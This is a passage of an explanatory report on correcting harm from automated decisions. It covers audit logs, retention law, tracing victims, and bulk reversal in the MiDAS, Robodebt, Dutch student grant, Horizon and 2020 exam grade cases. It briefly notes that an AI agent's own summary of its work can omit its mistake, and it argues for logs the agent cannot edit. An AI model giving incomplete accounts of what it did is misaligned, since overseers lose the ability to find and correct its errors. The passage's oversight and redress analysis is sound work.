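3. At the end of each day, the deployer sends the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor.
4. To check the log, a reviewer recomputes all the fingerprints from the start and compares the results with the auditor's copies.

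If an official changes the debt in entry 40, h₄₀ and every fingerprint after it will change too. The official could recompute the rest of the chain in seconds, but the result would not match what the auditor received.

Checking a chain from the start means reading everybody's entries. A variant called a Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then doing the same with the results until only one is left. In a log of a million entries, a person can confirm that their own entry is intact using about 20 other fingerprints, without seeing anyone else's data.

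A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Fujitsu sealed Horizon's archived files with checksums, a simpler version of the same idea. An intact seal meant that nobody had changed the file since it was sealed, but if a bug had created a false shortfall, the seal preserved it. A hash chain also cannot prove that the log is complete, because an event that the system never recorded leaves no gap. An official can still rewrite entries made since the last fingerprint went to the auditor. If somebody deletes the log, the auditor's fingerprints will show that it existed but can't restore it.

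### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging in AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

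Article 12 requires the logs to cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but they need not be decision records. It specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. A benefits agency could comply by logging when the system ran and what it produced, and still be unable to redo any of its decisions. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt.

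Keeping logs for six months is short compared with the time most of these faults took to surface. Ofqual's grades lasted four days, so six months would have been enough. Robodebt ran at full scale for 38 months. If its operators had deleted every log after six months, they would have had logs for about 16% of the debts when it was halted, assuming an even pace. The same policy in Michigan, where MiDAS ran without human review in most cases for 22 months, would have left logs for about 27%. It would have left no logs for income apportionment, since the last affected period ended 32 months before the problem became public.

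The people wronged earliest would lose their records first, and they have usually suffered the most knock-on harm. A better minimum retention period would match how long the deployer can reopen a decision. If an agency can reclaim a payment it made seven years ago, it should keep the records of that payment for at least seven years.

### Keeping records without building a dossier

Keeping all records for longer creates privacy risks. Benefit files contain details of illness, relationships and money, and the more of them an organisation keeps, the more thieves can steal. The organisation may also find new uses for old data. Robodebt depended on years of stored tax records, so longer retention without other limits could enable a similar scheme. To limit such risks, European data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose they hold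 it for.

That law does leave room for correcting mistakes. The right to erasure does not apply to data that somebody needs for a legal claim, and a person can ask an organisation to keep data for a claim when it would otherwise delete it. But few people will ask if they don't know anything went wrong, so the deployer has to design the system to keep such data without being asked.

A deployer could move decision records out of the everyday system after a few months and into a separate store, which staff could open to review or correct a decision but not to look for new debts. The deployer would delete details that the decision never used, such as an attached medical letter about another matter. Deletion would stop automatically for a whole class of cases when a credible warning arrived, such as a tribunal ruling against the method. Under this rule, Robodebt's operators would have had to stop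 deleting files years before the scheme ended.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the deployer can keep personal data outside it and store only a fingerprint inside, computed from the data and a long random number. Later, the deployer can delete both the data and the number, and the chain stays intact. Without the random number, anyone could guess an income or date of birth by fingerprinting every possible value, because there are few of them.

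The easiest way to keep a copy is to give one to the person the decision affects. If the notice reads "we have assumed that you earned $1,000 in each of these fortnights", the recipient has the inputs and the method on one page, and somebody who was out of work for half the year can see at once what went wrong.

### What an agent's log must add

A benefits system makes one kind of decision, and its designers know in advance which fields matter. An AI agent may take 30 different actions during one task, in systems belonging to several organisations. In the earlier example of a property company whose agent pursued the wrong person for unpaid rent, a log that read "contacted tenant about arrears, escalated to collections" would be nearly useless.

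The log must include every *tool call* (each request the agent sends to other software), with its exact contents and the reply. Here it would show that a search for the tenant's name returned two people and that the agent picked the wrong one. It would also include the reference numbers that the credit bureau and the debt collector sent back, which staff will need to get the report and the referral withdrawn. The software that carries out the calls should write these entries where the agent cannot edit them, because an agent's own summary can leave out the mistake.

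Each entry should also show who set the task, which permissions the agent was using, and whether a person approved that step. If an employee approved the referral to the debt collector, the log should include what was on the employee's screen, because someone who saw only a name and an amount could not have noticed that the address was wrong.

Finally, the log needs the prior state of whatever the agent is about to change. If the agent replaces the tenant's telephone number with the stranger's, a log of the tool call contains only the new number. Unless the software copied the old one first, the company will have to ask the tenant for it.

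## Finding and telling the people affected

Even with good records, a deployer has to work out which cases to reopen and tell the people involved. It can find these people by querying its records for every decision the fault affected, inferring who belongs to an affected group, or inviting people to come forward.

| Method | What it needs | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
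| Querying records | A field that identifies the faulty rule or version | Outsiders with no file, and people the search terms don't fit | People for whom the faulty rule happened to give the right answer |
| Inferring membership | Data on the group's traits and on how the system treated it | People harmed outside the group or period studied | Members whom a fair system would have treated the same way |
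| Inviting claims | Publicity, and some way to check a claim | People who never hear of it, don't recognise their own case or have given up | People who are mistaken about the cause, and some who are lying |

### How Michigan lost touch with the people it accused

*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency failed to reach many of the people it had accused through MiDAS. Contacting them should have been easy, since they had all once claimed benefits from the agency.

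When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. The second question came with a list of possible answers, including "I needed the money". Anyone who ticked that answer got a fraud finding, even if they had answered no to the first question. Claimants had 14 days to reply, or 10 if they had chosen paperless contact, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of intentional fraud.

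Claimants were unlikely to answer the questionnaire. For paperless claimants, MiDAS posted it to their online benefits account and sent a generic email telling them to check the account, without mentioning fraud. Because MiDAS searched back six years, many of these people had stopped claiming long ago and had little reason to log in. Paper questionnaires went to the last address on file. Letters often came back as undeliverable, and MiDAS kept sending more to the same addresses.

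People had 30 days after a fraud finding to appeal. After that, the system sent payment demands, intercepted tax refunds and then took money from wages. Michelle Davison called the agency in December 2014 and changed her address to a homeless shelter in Flint. The agency did not resend the questionnaire she had missed, and found her guilty of fraud less than three weeks later. She said she first learned of the finding when the agency took her 2015 federal tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

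Other claimants had a better chance of finding out. Somebody opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. But a log-in shows only that somebody opened the account. The agency charged Cahoo $28,380 in penalties, and an agency about to charge someone that much can reasonably be expected to telephone first.

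The corrections ran into the same problem. In October 2016 the agency mailed Kristen Mendyk the result of a new review of her case, and the letter came back as undeliverable. Yet until that July the agency had been collecting money from her tax refund and wages, almost $6,000 in all, so her employer could evidently have passed on a letter. A deployer that has taken money from someone can usually reach that person through the same channel, and it should send the correction that way.

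### Choosing which cases to search

A lawsuit settlement in 2017 committed the agency to reviewing the cases that MiDAS had decided automatically. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings matched the lawsuit's description of automatic decisions, but it chose to review every finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. It classed 64% of those as decided by computer.

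The full review covered about 67,700 cases and overturned about 44,000 findings. A list limited to 14.8% of the cases would have held about 10,000, so it would have left at least 34,000 of those findings in place. A deployer that wants to find everyone affected should therefore search for every case in which the faulty component was involved, even if an employee took the final step.

It should also count people separately from cases. The court described a state spreadsheet as covering 67,740 individuals, but the spreadsheet almost certainly lists cases, because the unappealed and appealed cases in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) add up to 67,739. Those cases involved only about 50,000 people.

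### The 93% error rate

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. The state overturned 20,965 of these and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that this batch was only part of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. When the agency finished its review, it put the error rate for findings by the computer alone at 85%.

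Judges have attributed the 93% figure to Michigan's Auditor General, but nobody seems to have produced the audit. According to the federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the claimants' lawyer conceded that the state had never provided such a report and that the figure came from news articles. It more likely originated in the unemployment agency's own review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases in 2016.

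In most of the reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had not intended fraud but had still received too much money. Its reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, so the reversal rate mainly measures how often the agency lacked proof of intent. Because the fraud penalty was four times the overpayment, removing the finding cut the bill by 80% even for someone who had to repay the benefits.

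According to the State of Michigan, 15% of the staff-assisted findings that the agency had overturned by May 2017 were reversed because it had managed to contact the claimant and learn something new. In another 7.5%, the missing information had reached the agency after the original decision and was already on file.

### When the appeal period starts

In Michigan the 30 days run from the date the agency mails or personally serves the notice. At that time, the agency could reopen an older case for good cause, but only if the request came within a year. (Since July 2018, the limit for fraud findings has been three years.) A person who first heard of the debt when a tax refund disappeared could easily have missed both deadlines.

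Lillian Scott was one of them. On 9 May 2014 the agency issued her six documents under four case numbers, and it later took her tax refunds and part of her wages. She protested in March 2018, which would have been too late even under the three-year limit. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals had to accept an earlier finding that she had received the notices, but it ruled in her favour because the fraud notice contained no reasons, so nobody could have prepared a defence from it. The court gave her a new 30 days to challenge that notice. She could no longer contest a separate notice, about whether she had quit her job voluntarily, because it did contain reasons.

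Scott's case shows that a bad notice can restart the time limit, but she needed five years of proceedings to establish this. Most victims will never manage to do so if each has to do it individually.

The state had also applied the deadline to its own reviews. In May 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the governor's office, state law barred reviews of cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, replied that the federal Department of Labor disagreed where the state had broken federal rules. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed cases going back to October 2013. A deployer can avoid this dispute by starting the appeal period when it has evidence that the person knows about the decision, such as a reply or a telephone call, and by starting a new period whenever it discovers a fault in the system.

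In *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), the State of Michigan reported refunding more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents and asked the public to help it find about 500 more. By those figures, it had found almost 99% of the people due a refund, between three and a half and five and a half years after the original decisions.

### The Dutch student grants

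The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. To catch students who claimed this grant while living at home, it used a risk profile to choose whom to investigate, and inspectors then visited their addresses. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that about 21,500 students went through these checks between 2013 and 2022. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, to those in vocational education, and to those whose address was close to their parents'.

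None of these criteria mentions ethnic origin, but the accounting firm PwC found it plausible that students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background had faced more checks than the risk profile alone would justify. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science concluded in March 2024 that this was indirect discrimination, meaning an apparently neutral process had put certain groups at a disadvantage without justification. The minister apologised. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority found direct discrimination, because the criteria themselves had no objective justification.

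PwC had no data on the students' own backgrounds. The national statistics office, CBS, linked its data on those backgrounds to DUO's records of all grant recipients and the outcome of each stage of the checks. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, analysed the linked data, and the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science told parliament that the results confirmed its earlier conclusion.

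A study like this can show that a group suffered discrimination, but it can't identify which members would not have been checked under a fair system. Suppose fair selection would have sent inspectors to 100 students, and the biased profile sent them to 150. Fifty students were visited because of the bias, but all 150 files look alike, so each student has a one-in-three chance of being among the 50. If each student had to prove that bias was the more likely cause of their visit, all 150 would lose, including the 50 who were visited because of it.

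The Dutch government chose a legal ground that made this question unnecessary. In November 2024 it decided to reverse every financial measure taken between 2012 and June 2023 under the risk-based checks because, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, DUO had obtained the information behind those decisions unlawfully. This applied to every student the checks had selected, whatever their background and whether or not they had broken the rules, so DUO could take the list straight from its own files of fines and repayment demands.

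The government set aside €61 million for just over 10,000 students, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, which works out to about €6,000 each. (Computable describes the 10,000 as students with a migration background, which is probably a mistake because the repayment covers everyone.) DUO began paying in September 2025, when the oldest cases were about 13 years old.

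Some of the money will go to students who did live with their parents. This seems acceptable, because identifying them would mean relying on the same home visits that the government had just declared unlawful. It is more troubling that refunds miss some of the people affected. About half of the students who went through the checks never received a fine or a demand, so they have nothing to get back, although the same profile had selected them and may have led to an inspector visiting their home. The ministry accepts that students may also have suffered other damage, financial or otherwise, and a list of fines won't identify everyone who did.

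### Asking people to come forward

An invitation to come forward reaches people whom the deployer's files can't identify, which is why parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could register themselves as victims. But it favours people who follow the news, open official letters and still have some trust in the organisation that wronged them, and a deadline makes this worse. Under the settlement of a class action over MiDAS, claimants had to return a signed release by 19 August 2024 or risk losing their payment. *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024) warned them a few days beforehand. If a deployer already knows whom it owes and how much, it should pay without waiting for a form.

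Invitations have another use, which is to estimate how many people the records search has missed. Suppose the search finds 8,000 victims. An invitation then produces 2,000 valid claims, 1,600 of them from people already on the list. The records caught 80% of the people who came forward. If they caught the same share of everyone, there are about 10,000 victims:

8,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,600 = 10,000

The two lists together contain 8,400 people, so about 1,600 are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, which is probably too optimistic here. Someone who has moved abroad may be missing from the files and also unaware of the invitation, so the true number missing is probably higher. Still, a deployer that finds only half of its valid claimants on its own list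 knows that its search needs to improve.

### Victims who are strangers to the deployer

All three methods work badly for the stranger whom the property company's agent mistook for a tenant. The stranger isn't in the company's records, isn't part of any group that anyone would think to study, and is unlikely to notice an invitation from a company they have never dealt with. They have an email demanding rent, and they may later find a default on their credit file. The search has to start from the email or the default and lead back to the company.

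Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents themselves that would make this possible. Identity binding ties an agent or its actions to a person or organisation with legal responsibility. Certification lets others check claims about the agent's properties or behaviour. An agent identifier distinguishes one running copy of an agent from others and can carry this information with it. In the rent example, the pieces might fit together like this:

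1. The company proves its legal identity to a registry and receives a digital credential.
2. Each time the agent starts a task, its software creates a new identifier and signs it with that credential.
3. The software attaches the identifier to the email, the report to the credit bureau and the referral to the debt collector.
4. The stranger enters the identifier on the registry's website and gets the company's name and a complaints address staffed by people.
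5. The company searches its log for the identifier and finds everything else the agent did during that task, including the referral that the stranger doesn't yet know about.

The last step depends on the log of tool calls. With an identifier but no log, the stranger would know whom to blame, but the company couldn't find the other errors.

Parts of this already exist. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends the standards behind ordinary web log-ins so that an agent can show who authorised it and for what. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, an agent signs its requests to websites, and the site checks the signature against a key that the operator publishes. This helps website owners, but it doesn't help someone who receives an email or a debt collector's call, because the signature stays with the web request.

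Identifiers also work only for operators who use them. A large website or credit bureau can refuse requests from unidentified agents, which would give honest operators a good reason to adopt identifiers, but a private person can't realistically do the same with incoming email. Fraudsters will omit the identifier or steal someone else's, so the system is mostly useful for accidents by companies willing to answer for them.

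Outsiders also need a way to contact an organisation, so that a warning like OpenAI's about the Medicare breach quickly reaches someone who can act on it. The 2022 standard security.txt lets any organisation publish a security contact in a file at a predictable place on its website. The file costs almost nothing to publish, but somebody has to read the messages.

### Who has a legal right to be told

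Most duties to report AI incidents run to a regulator.

| Duty | Who receives the report | Duty to tell the victim |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None |
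| California's SB 53 (2025): critical safety incidents with frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | None |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 33 and 34: breaches of personal data | Data protection authority | Yes, if the breach probably creates a high risk for that person |

A regulator can order a deployer to contact people, but the first three duties don't require the deployer to do so without an order. The data protection rule comes closest to a right to know, but it covers only security breaches that expose, alter or destroy personal data. If the property company were in Europe, its email might count as a breach because it revealed the tenant's arrears to a stranger, and the company might then have to warn the tenant. The rule wouldn't require it to tell the stranger about the false default, which does far more damage.

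Article 19 of the regulation also helps a little. It requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to inform everyone it passed the data to, which here would include the bureau and the collector. The AI Act requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them. That gives people a reason to be suspicious, but they still aren't told when a particular decision was wrong.

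The duty to notify victims of a data breach has an exception for cases where contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. The organisation can make a public announcement instead, which in practice leaves victims to come forward themselves. A duty to notify people affected by faulty decisions should allow a public announcement only after the deployer has tried every channel it used to cause the harm. For example, a company whose agent emailed a demand to a stranger can email a retraction to the same address.

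### What it costs in privacy

Finding victims later may require data that a careful organisation would prefer not to hold. DUO could not have measured discrimination by migration background from its own files. Collecting that information from every student would have created a register that someone could misuse, perhaps to choose whom to inspect. Having CBS, the statistics office, link the data avoided this. CBS may use such data only for statistics, so it could help establish the pattern but could not supply a list of students by origin.

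The EU's AI Act allows some processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation does not require an organisation to keep identifying data solely to comply with the regulation later. A company could therefore delete an outsider's email address as soon as the task ends, and would then have no way to send an apology. A sensible compromise is to keep one contact route for each outsider whom an agent has reported, charged or accused, for as long as the consequences can last, and to keep nothing about outsiders whom it only looked up.

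Agent identifiers also create a privacy risk. If a person's agent used one permanent identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a bank and a political party could combine their records into a detailed picture of that person. Using a new identifier for each task makes this much harder, as long as only the company operating the agent holds the key that links the identifiers. A thief or a government could still get the key from the company, so the key needs strong protection and a deletion date.

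The person making a complaint doesn't need the key. The stranger needs the company to remove the default and call off the debt collector, and it can do both without revealing which employee gave the agent its task.

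## Reversing decisions in bulk

A deployer that knows whom it has wronged can reopen their cases one at a time. The alternative is *bulk reversal*, cancelling or correcting a whole class of decisions without first judging each one. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations abandon algorithms, found that most of these organisations never reconsidered the decisions their algorithms had already made. For example, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody re-examined the résumés that a discarded hiring tool had rejected.

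### When to cancel without reviewing

Bulk reversal cancels some decisions that were right. Individual review avoids this, but it takes staff time and leaves wrong decisions standing until somebody gets to them. A simple test compares the two costs for an average case. The deployer should cancel everything if

(1 − p)G < c + pH

where p is the share of decisions that are wrong, G is the cost of cancelling a correct one, c is the cost of reviewing one case, and H is the harm a wrong decision does while the person waits for a review. On the left, a share 1 − p of the cancellations are mistakes, and each costs G. On the right, every case costs c to review, and a share p of the people also suffer H.

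Suppose that cancelling a valid debt costs an agency $5,000, a review costs $300, and a false debt does $1,000 of harm during the wait. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Share of debts that are wrong | Cost per case of cancelling all | Cost per case of reviewing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07 × $5,000 = $350 | $300 + 0.93 × $1,000 = $1,230 | Cancel all |
| 20% | 0.80 × $5,000 = $4,000 | $300 + 0.20 × $1,000 = $500 | Review |

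The higher share is the reversal rate from the first batch of Michigan fraud cases decided by computer. The two costs are equal when p = (G − c) ÷ (G + H), which is about 78% here. If the agency has so few reviewers that the harm of waiting rises to $4,000, the threshold falls to 52%, so an agency that reviews cases slowly should be more willing to cancel decisions.

The agency can estimate p by reviewing a random sample first. With 200 cases, the estimate will usually be within about six percentage points of p, and the review will cost $60,000.

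Relying on the average error rate can lead to a costlier choice, though, when some groups of debts are much worse than others. Suppose 1,000 debts fall into two equal groups, with 95% of the debts wrong in the first and 10% in the second. Overall, 52.5% are wrong, so the agency would review everything under the test, at a total cost of $825,000. Cancelling the first group and reviewing the second would cost only $325,000. Before applying the test, the agency should look for a feature of the files that separates the debts most likely to be wrong from the rest.

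The test leaves out several other things. It assumes that reviewers reach the right answer, but they can't if the records don't contain it. It counts a dollar lost by the treasury the same as a dollar lost by someone behind on rent. It ignores legal limits, such as the chance that a court might not let an agency keep money it collected unlawfully, even from people who really had been overpaid. It also omits the option of suspending all the decisions while staff review them, which is often better than either choice in the table.

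### The Robodebt refunds

Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November 2019, but at first it didn't cancel existing debts. On 29 May 2020 the government announced it would refund about 470,000 debts. The New Daily (2020) reported that 373,000 people would get back more than $720 million, including interest and recovery fees.

The number of debts kept rising. By August it had reached 525,648, according to Manthorpe (2021), in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*. Manthorpe was then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. (The figure of about 526,000 people in some news reports is probably this count of debts, since many people had more than one.)

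The government replaced each debt with a decision that the person owed nothing. It needed no new law to do this, because social security law already let the head of the department review a decision and set it aside. The test supports this choice. If a "wrong" debt means an unlawful one, every debt based on averaging was wrong, and p is 1. Some recipients had been overpaid, but the agency could not tell from its records which ones.

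Even so, the agency had to go through the debts one by one, because its software had not recorded which ones relied on averaging. Staff began with files showing identical earnings every fortnight, a pattern that averaging produces and casual work seldom does. By the end of February 2020, they had classified 96% of the debts. That month they widened the search to debts raised before the online system existed and others the first search had missed, and found more than 97,000 further averaged debts. If the software had recorded how each debt was calculated, a database query would have replaced most of this work.

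About 70% of the programme's debts turned out to involve averaging, so roughly 225,000 rested entirely on other evidence, such as payslips. With the illustrative costs above, 70% is slightly below the threshold for cancelling every debt, so sorting them first was reasonable.

The agency kept collecting each debt until staff had classified it, because its system could not freeze one type of debt without also freezing whatever else the person owed. Manthorpe concluded that it should have paused them all, since pausing a valid debt does far less damage than collecting an invalid one. In the test's terms, G for a pause is only the cost of getting the money a few months late.

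The refunds went well. In July 2020 the agency wrote to current welfare recipients to say the money would arrive automatically in their usual benefits account within two to four weeks. Former recipients had to confirm their bank details and were then usually paid within five working days. Nobody had to submit evidence. The agency had paid most refunds by November, and by January 2025, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds*, it still owed money to a very small number of former recipients it couldn't contact or pay.

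If someone had challenged a debt that relied on averaging and a tribunal had affirmed it, the agency did not simply refund it with the others. In April 2021 Manthorpe was still urging the agency to find a way to refund these debts.

### The Robodebt settlements

The refunds did not compensate people for being pursued. A class action was filed on the day the government stopped relying on averaging alone. It led to a settlement of about $112 million in June 2021, which went to people who had repaid at least part of a debt.

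The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. In September 2024, two members of the class sought permission to appeal against the settlement so they could argue misfeasance in public office, meaning here that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. Before the court could hear the appeal, the government agreed in 2025 to pay up to $548.5 million more, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

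The new settlement lets people choose between a standard payment and an individual assessment. Most people who repaid a false debt can take $1,750 without providing evidence. People who never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount taken from them, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death.

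People who choose an individual assessment face a longer wait. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028.

People had to register for this money but not for the refunds. SBS reported that about 125,000 did, and Beach put the number of people charged with unlawful debts at about 433,000. Fewer than three in ten is a poor result when the agency had records of everyone it had charged, though some of the others may have suffered little and decided not to register. The law firm running the scheme estimates its costs at about $57 million, or roughly $455 for each person who registered.

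### The Horizon convictions

The Post Office could not reverse its mistakes itself, as Services Australia did, because a prosecutor cannot quash a conviction. Appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred of the more than 900 convictions.

Parliament therefore did it by statute. The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) quashed every qualifying conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on the day it became law, 24 May 2024. A conviction qualified if it met a short list of conditions:

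- The offence was theft, fraud, false accounting, money laundering, handling stolen goods or a closely related crime.
- The alleged offence took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
- The person ran or worked in a post office that was using Horizon at the time, and the charge concerned that work.
- In England and Wales, the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service had brought the case. Northern Ireland had its own list of prosecutors.
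- The Court of Appeal had not already considered the conviction.

Nobody had to show that Horizon had caused the shortfall in a particular branch. Services Australia's staff classified each debt before cancelling it, but the Act quashed the convictions first and then required officials to find the people, so nobody who qualified stayed convicted while waiting for a clerk to reach their file. Once officials identify a case, the convicting court must correct its record, and the officials must try to notify the person, or their representatives if they have died.

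The conditions excluded sub-postmasters convicted over shortfalls in Capture, the older accounting software, unless Horizon was also in use during the alleged offence. They also excluded cases brought by other prosecutors, such as the benefits department. The Act did not cover Scotland, which has its own legal system, but the Scottish Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* became law three weeks later, on 13 June.

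The exclusion of cases that the Court of Appeal had considered is harder to defend. It makes sense for people whose appeals failed after the judges knew about Horizon's bugs, but it also covers anyone the court turned away years earlier, when the Post Office still insisted that the system worked. Those people remained convicted, while colleagues who had never appealed were cleared. The Act allows them to appeal again, though that puts the burden back on them. The Scottish Parliament left this exclusion out of its own Act.

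Parliament's intervention was controversial because deciding who is guilty is the job of the courts. A legislature that can quash whole classes of convictions could one day do so for its political allies. The Act also did not distinguish innocent sub-postmasters from any who had stolen money, and ministers accepted that it would probably clear some guilty people.

The Act's defenders replied that the courts could help only those who came forward, and that many victims were old or wanted nothing more to do with the legal system. Years after the events, the evidence needed for a fair review was often gone. The Act also left earlier appeal rulings in place, so Parliament did not contradict any judgment the Court of Appeal had made.

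The reply is convincing here, mainly because the usual safeguard had failed. The Post Office was both the supposed victim and the prosecutor in most of the cases, and it often hadn't looked at the data that might have cleared the defendant. The test supports the same conclusion. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If leaving an innocent person convicted is ten times as bad as clearing a guilty one, and a review would come too late to help, quashing every conviction is right whenever more than one in 11 is wrong, even if the reviews cost nothing.

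### England's exam grades

England reversed its exam grades in four days, largely because a replacement for each grade already existed. Schools had sent the exam boards the grade teachers thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and the boards had kept these original grades after the model adjusted them.

At first the government expected schools to appeal against wrong results. On 17 August 2020 the regulator decided that pupils would instead get the teachers' grade or the model's grade, whichever was higher. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, said that appeals were burdening teachers as they prepared for the new term and causing pupils anxiety. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said the next day that there was too much unfairness for an appeals process to resolve (statement reproduced in Williamson (2020), *Gavin Williamson*).

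Waiting also did more harm each day, because universities were filling their places. Results for GCSEs, the exams that pupils usually take at 16, were not due until 20 August. The boards had time to change them before release, so no GCSE pupil had to wait for a correction.

The replacement grades had their own faults. Research Professional News (2020) reported Ofqual's warning that using teachers' grades without adjustment would raise the share of A-levels at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Giving pupils the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's could only add to this. The rule protected pupils whom the model had marked up, about 2% of results, but it also meant that the correction fixed only the grades that the model had set too low. A pupil whose teachers had been strict gained nothing and could not challenge their judgement. Ofqual's guidance, *Changes to awarding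 of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), limited appeals to administrative mistakes, such as confusing two pupils with similar names. Unhappy pupils could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that year.

The new grades did not automatically bring back lost university places. On 19 August, UCAS, the university admissions service, received better grades for 160,000 students in England (UCAS, 2020). About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice, but about 15,000 had been rejected and now met the original conditions. Other students might already have taken those places.

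The government scrapped its cap on undergraduate numbers, so universities could create more places. UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020) reports that by 11 September, 87% of the roughly 15,000 students across the UK who had missed their first choice and now qualified had a place at one of their original choices or somewhere comparable. Fewer than 10% had no place at all, and some of those may have failed another condition, such as a professional test. That is a good outcome for such a late correction, but it depended on universities having room to expand, which an employer that has filled its only vacancy doesn't have.

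### The same reversal in Bangladesh

British exam boards also run A-levels abroad, where they used a similar process. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of that process in Bangladesh and whether the reversal undid them. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them in Dhaka, and had 103 informal conversations. Of the 47 interviewees, 44 took part in a second round, in which the researchers asked whether the algorithm still affected them after its removal.

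The boards had asked for teachers' grades based on past work, and for a ranking of students with no ties. Both requests fit poorly with local practice. Students often do most of their studying in the 30 to 60 days before the exam, and many schools kept no detailed records of earlier work. Schools improvised by setting past papers, sometimes ten years' worth in a subject, and some students copied from the published answers. Teachers also tended to mark practice exams harshly to make students work harder. Some assumed that the algorithm would raise the grades to compensate.

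The calculated grades came out on 11 August and led to protests. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours, because students blamed the teachers they knew and could not reach the boards. Six days later Cambridge, the board the study followed most closely, withdrew the calculated grades and promised that nobody would get less than their teacher's grade. All 33 students in the study kept their grade or got a better one.

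But nobody had asked the teachers to grade again. All 14 said they would have graded differently if they had been allowed to rank students as tied. One said "the ghost of the algorithm is still there". Ehsan and colleagues call such lasting effects an *algorithmic imprint*. They found it in people's relationships and mental well-being as well as in the grades.

The interviews cannot show how many grades the ranking changed, or by how much. The sample was not random, the interviews began almost a year after the events, and the questions in the second round could have encouraged people to see an effect of the ranking on the grades. According to Ofqual's guidance for England, moving a pupil up or down the ranking would leave the teacher's grade unchanged. But a teacher who has to put two equally good students in order could plausibly start to see a difference between them. The boards' replacement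 grades had been created as an input to the model, so the boards could not use them to recover the grades teachers would have given without it.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Wong and Rieder, 2025) returns to the Bangladeshi case to argue that correcting a decision should be accompanied by "moral repair", which includes identifying who was responsible, admitting the wrong and giving assurances that it won't happen again. This seems right, since several students in the study said they still felt wronged after getting better grades, although an apology will help little if the practical damage remains.

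### What cancelling a decision leaves in place

Other systems, sometimes within the same organisation, may keep using a decision after the deployer has cancelled it. Australian law barred anyone with a debt to the government from getting lump-sum advances of certain welfare payments. Robodebt recipients were still barred after the agency had accepted that averaging was not a sufficient basis for their debts. Manthorpe received complaints from people in this position, and the agency later gave them priority for refunds.

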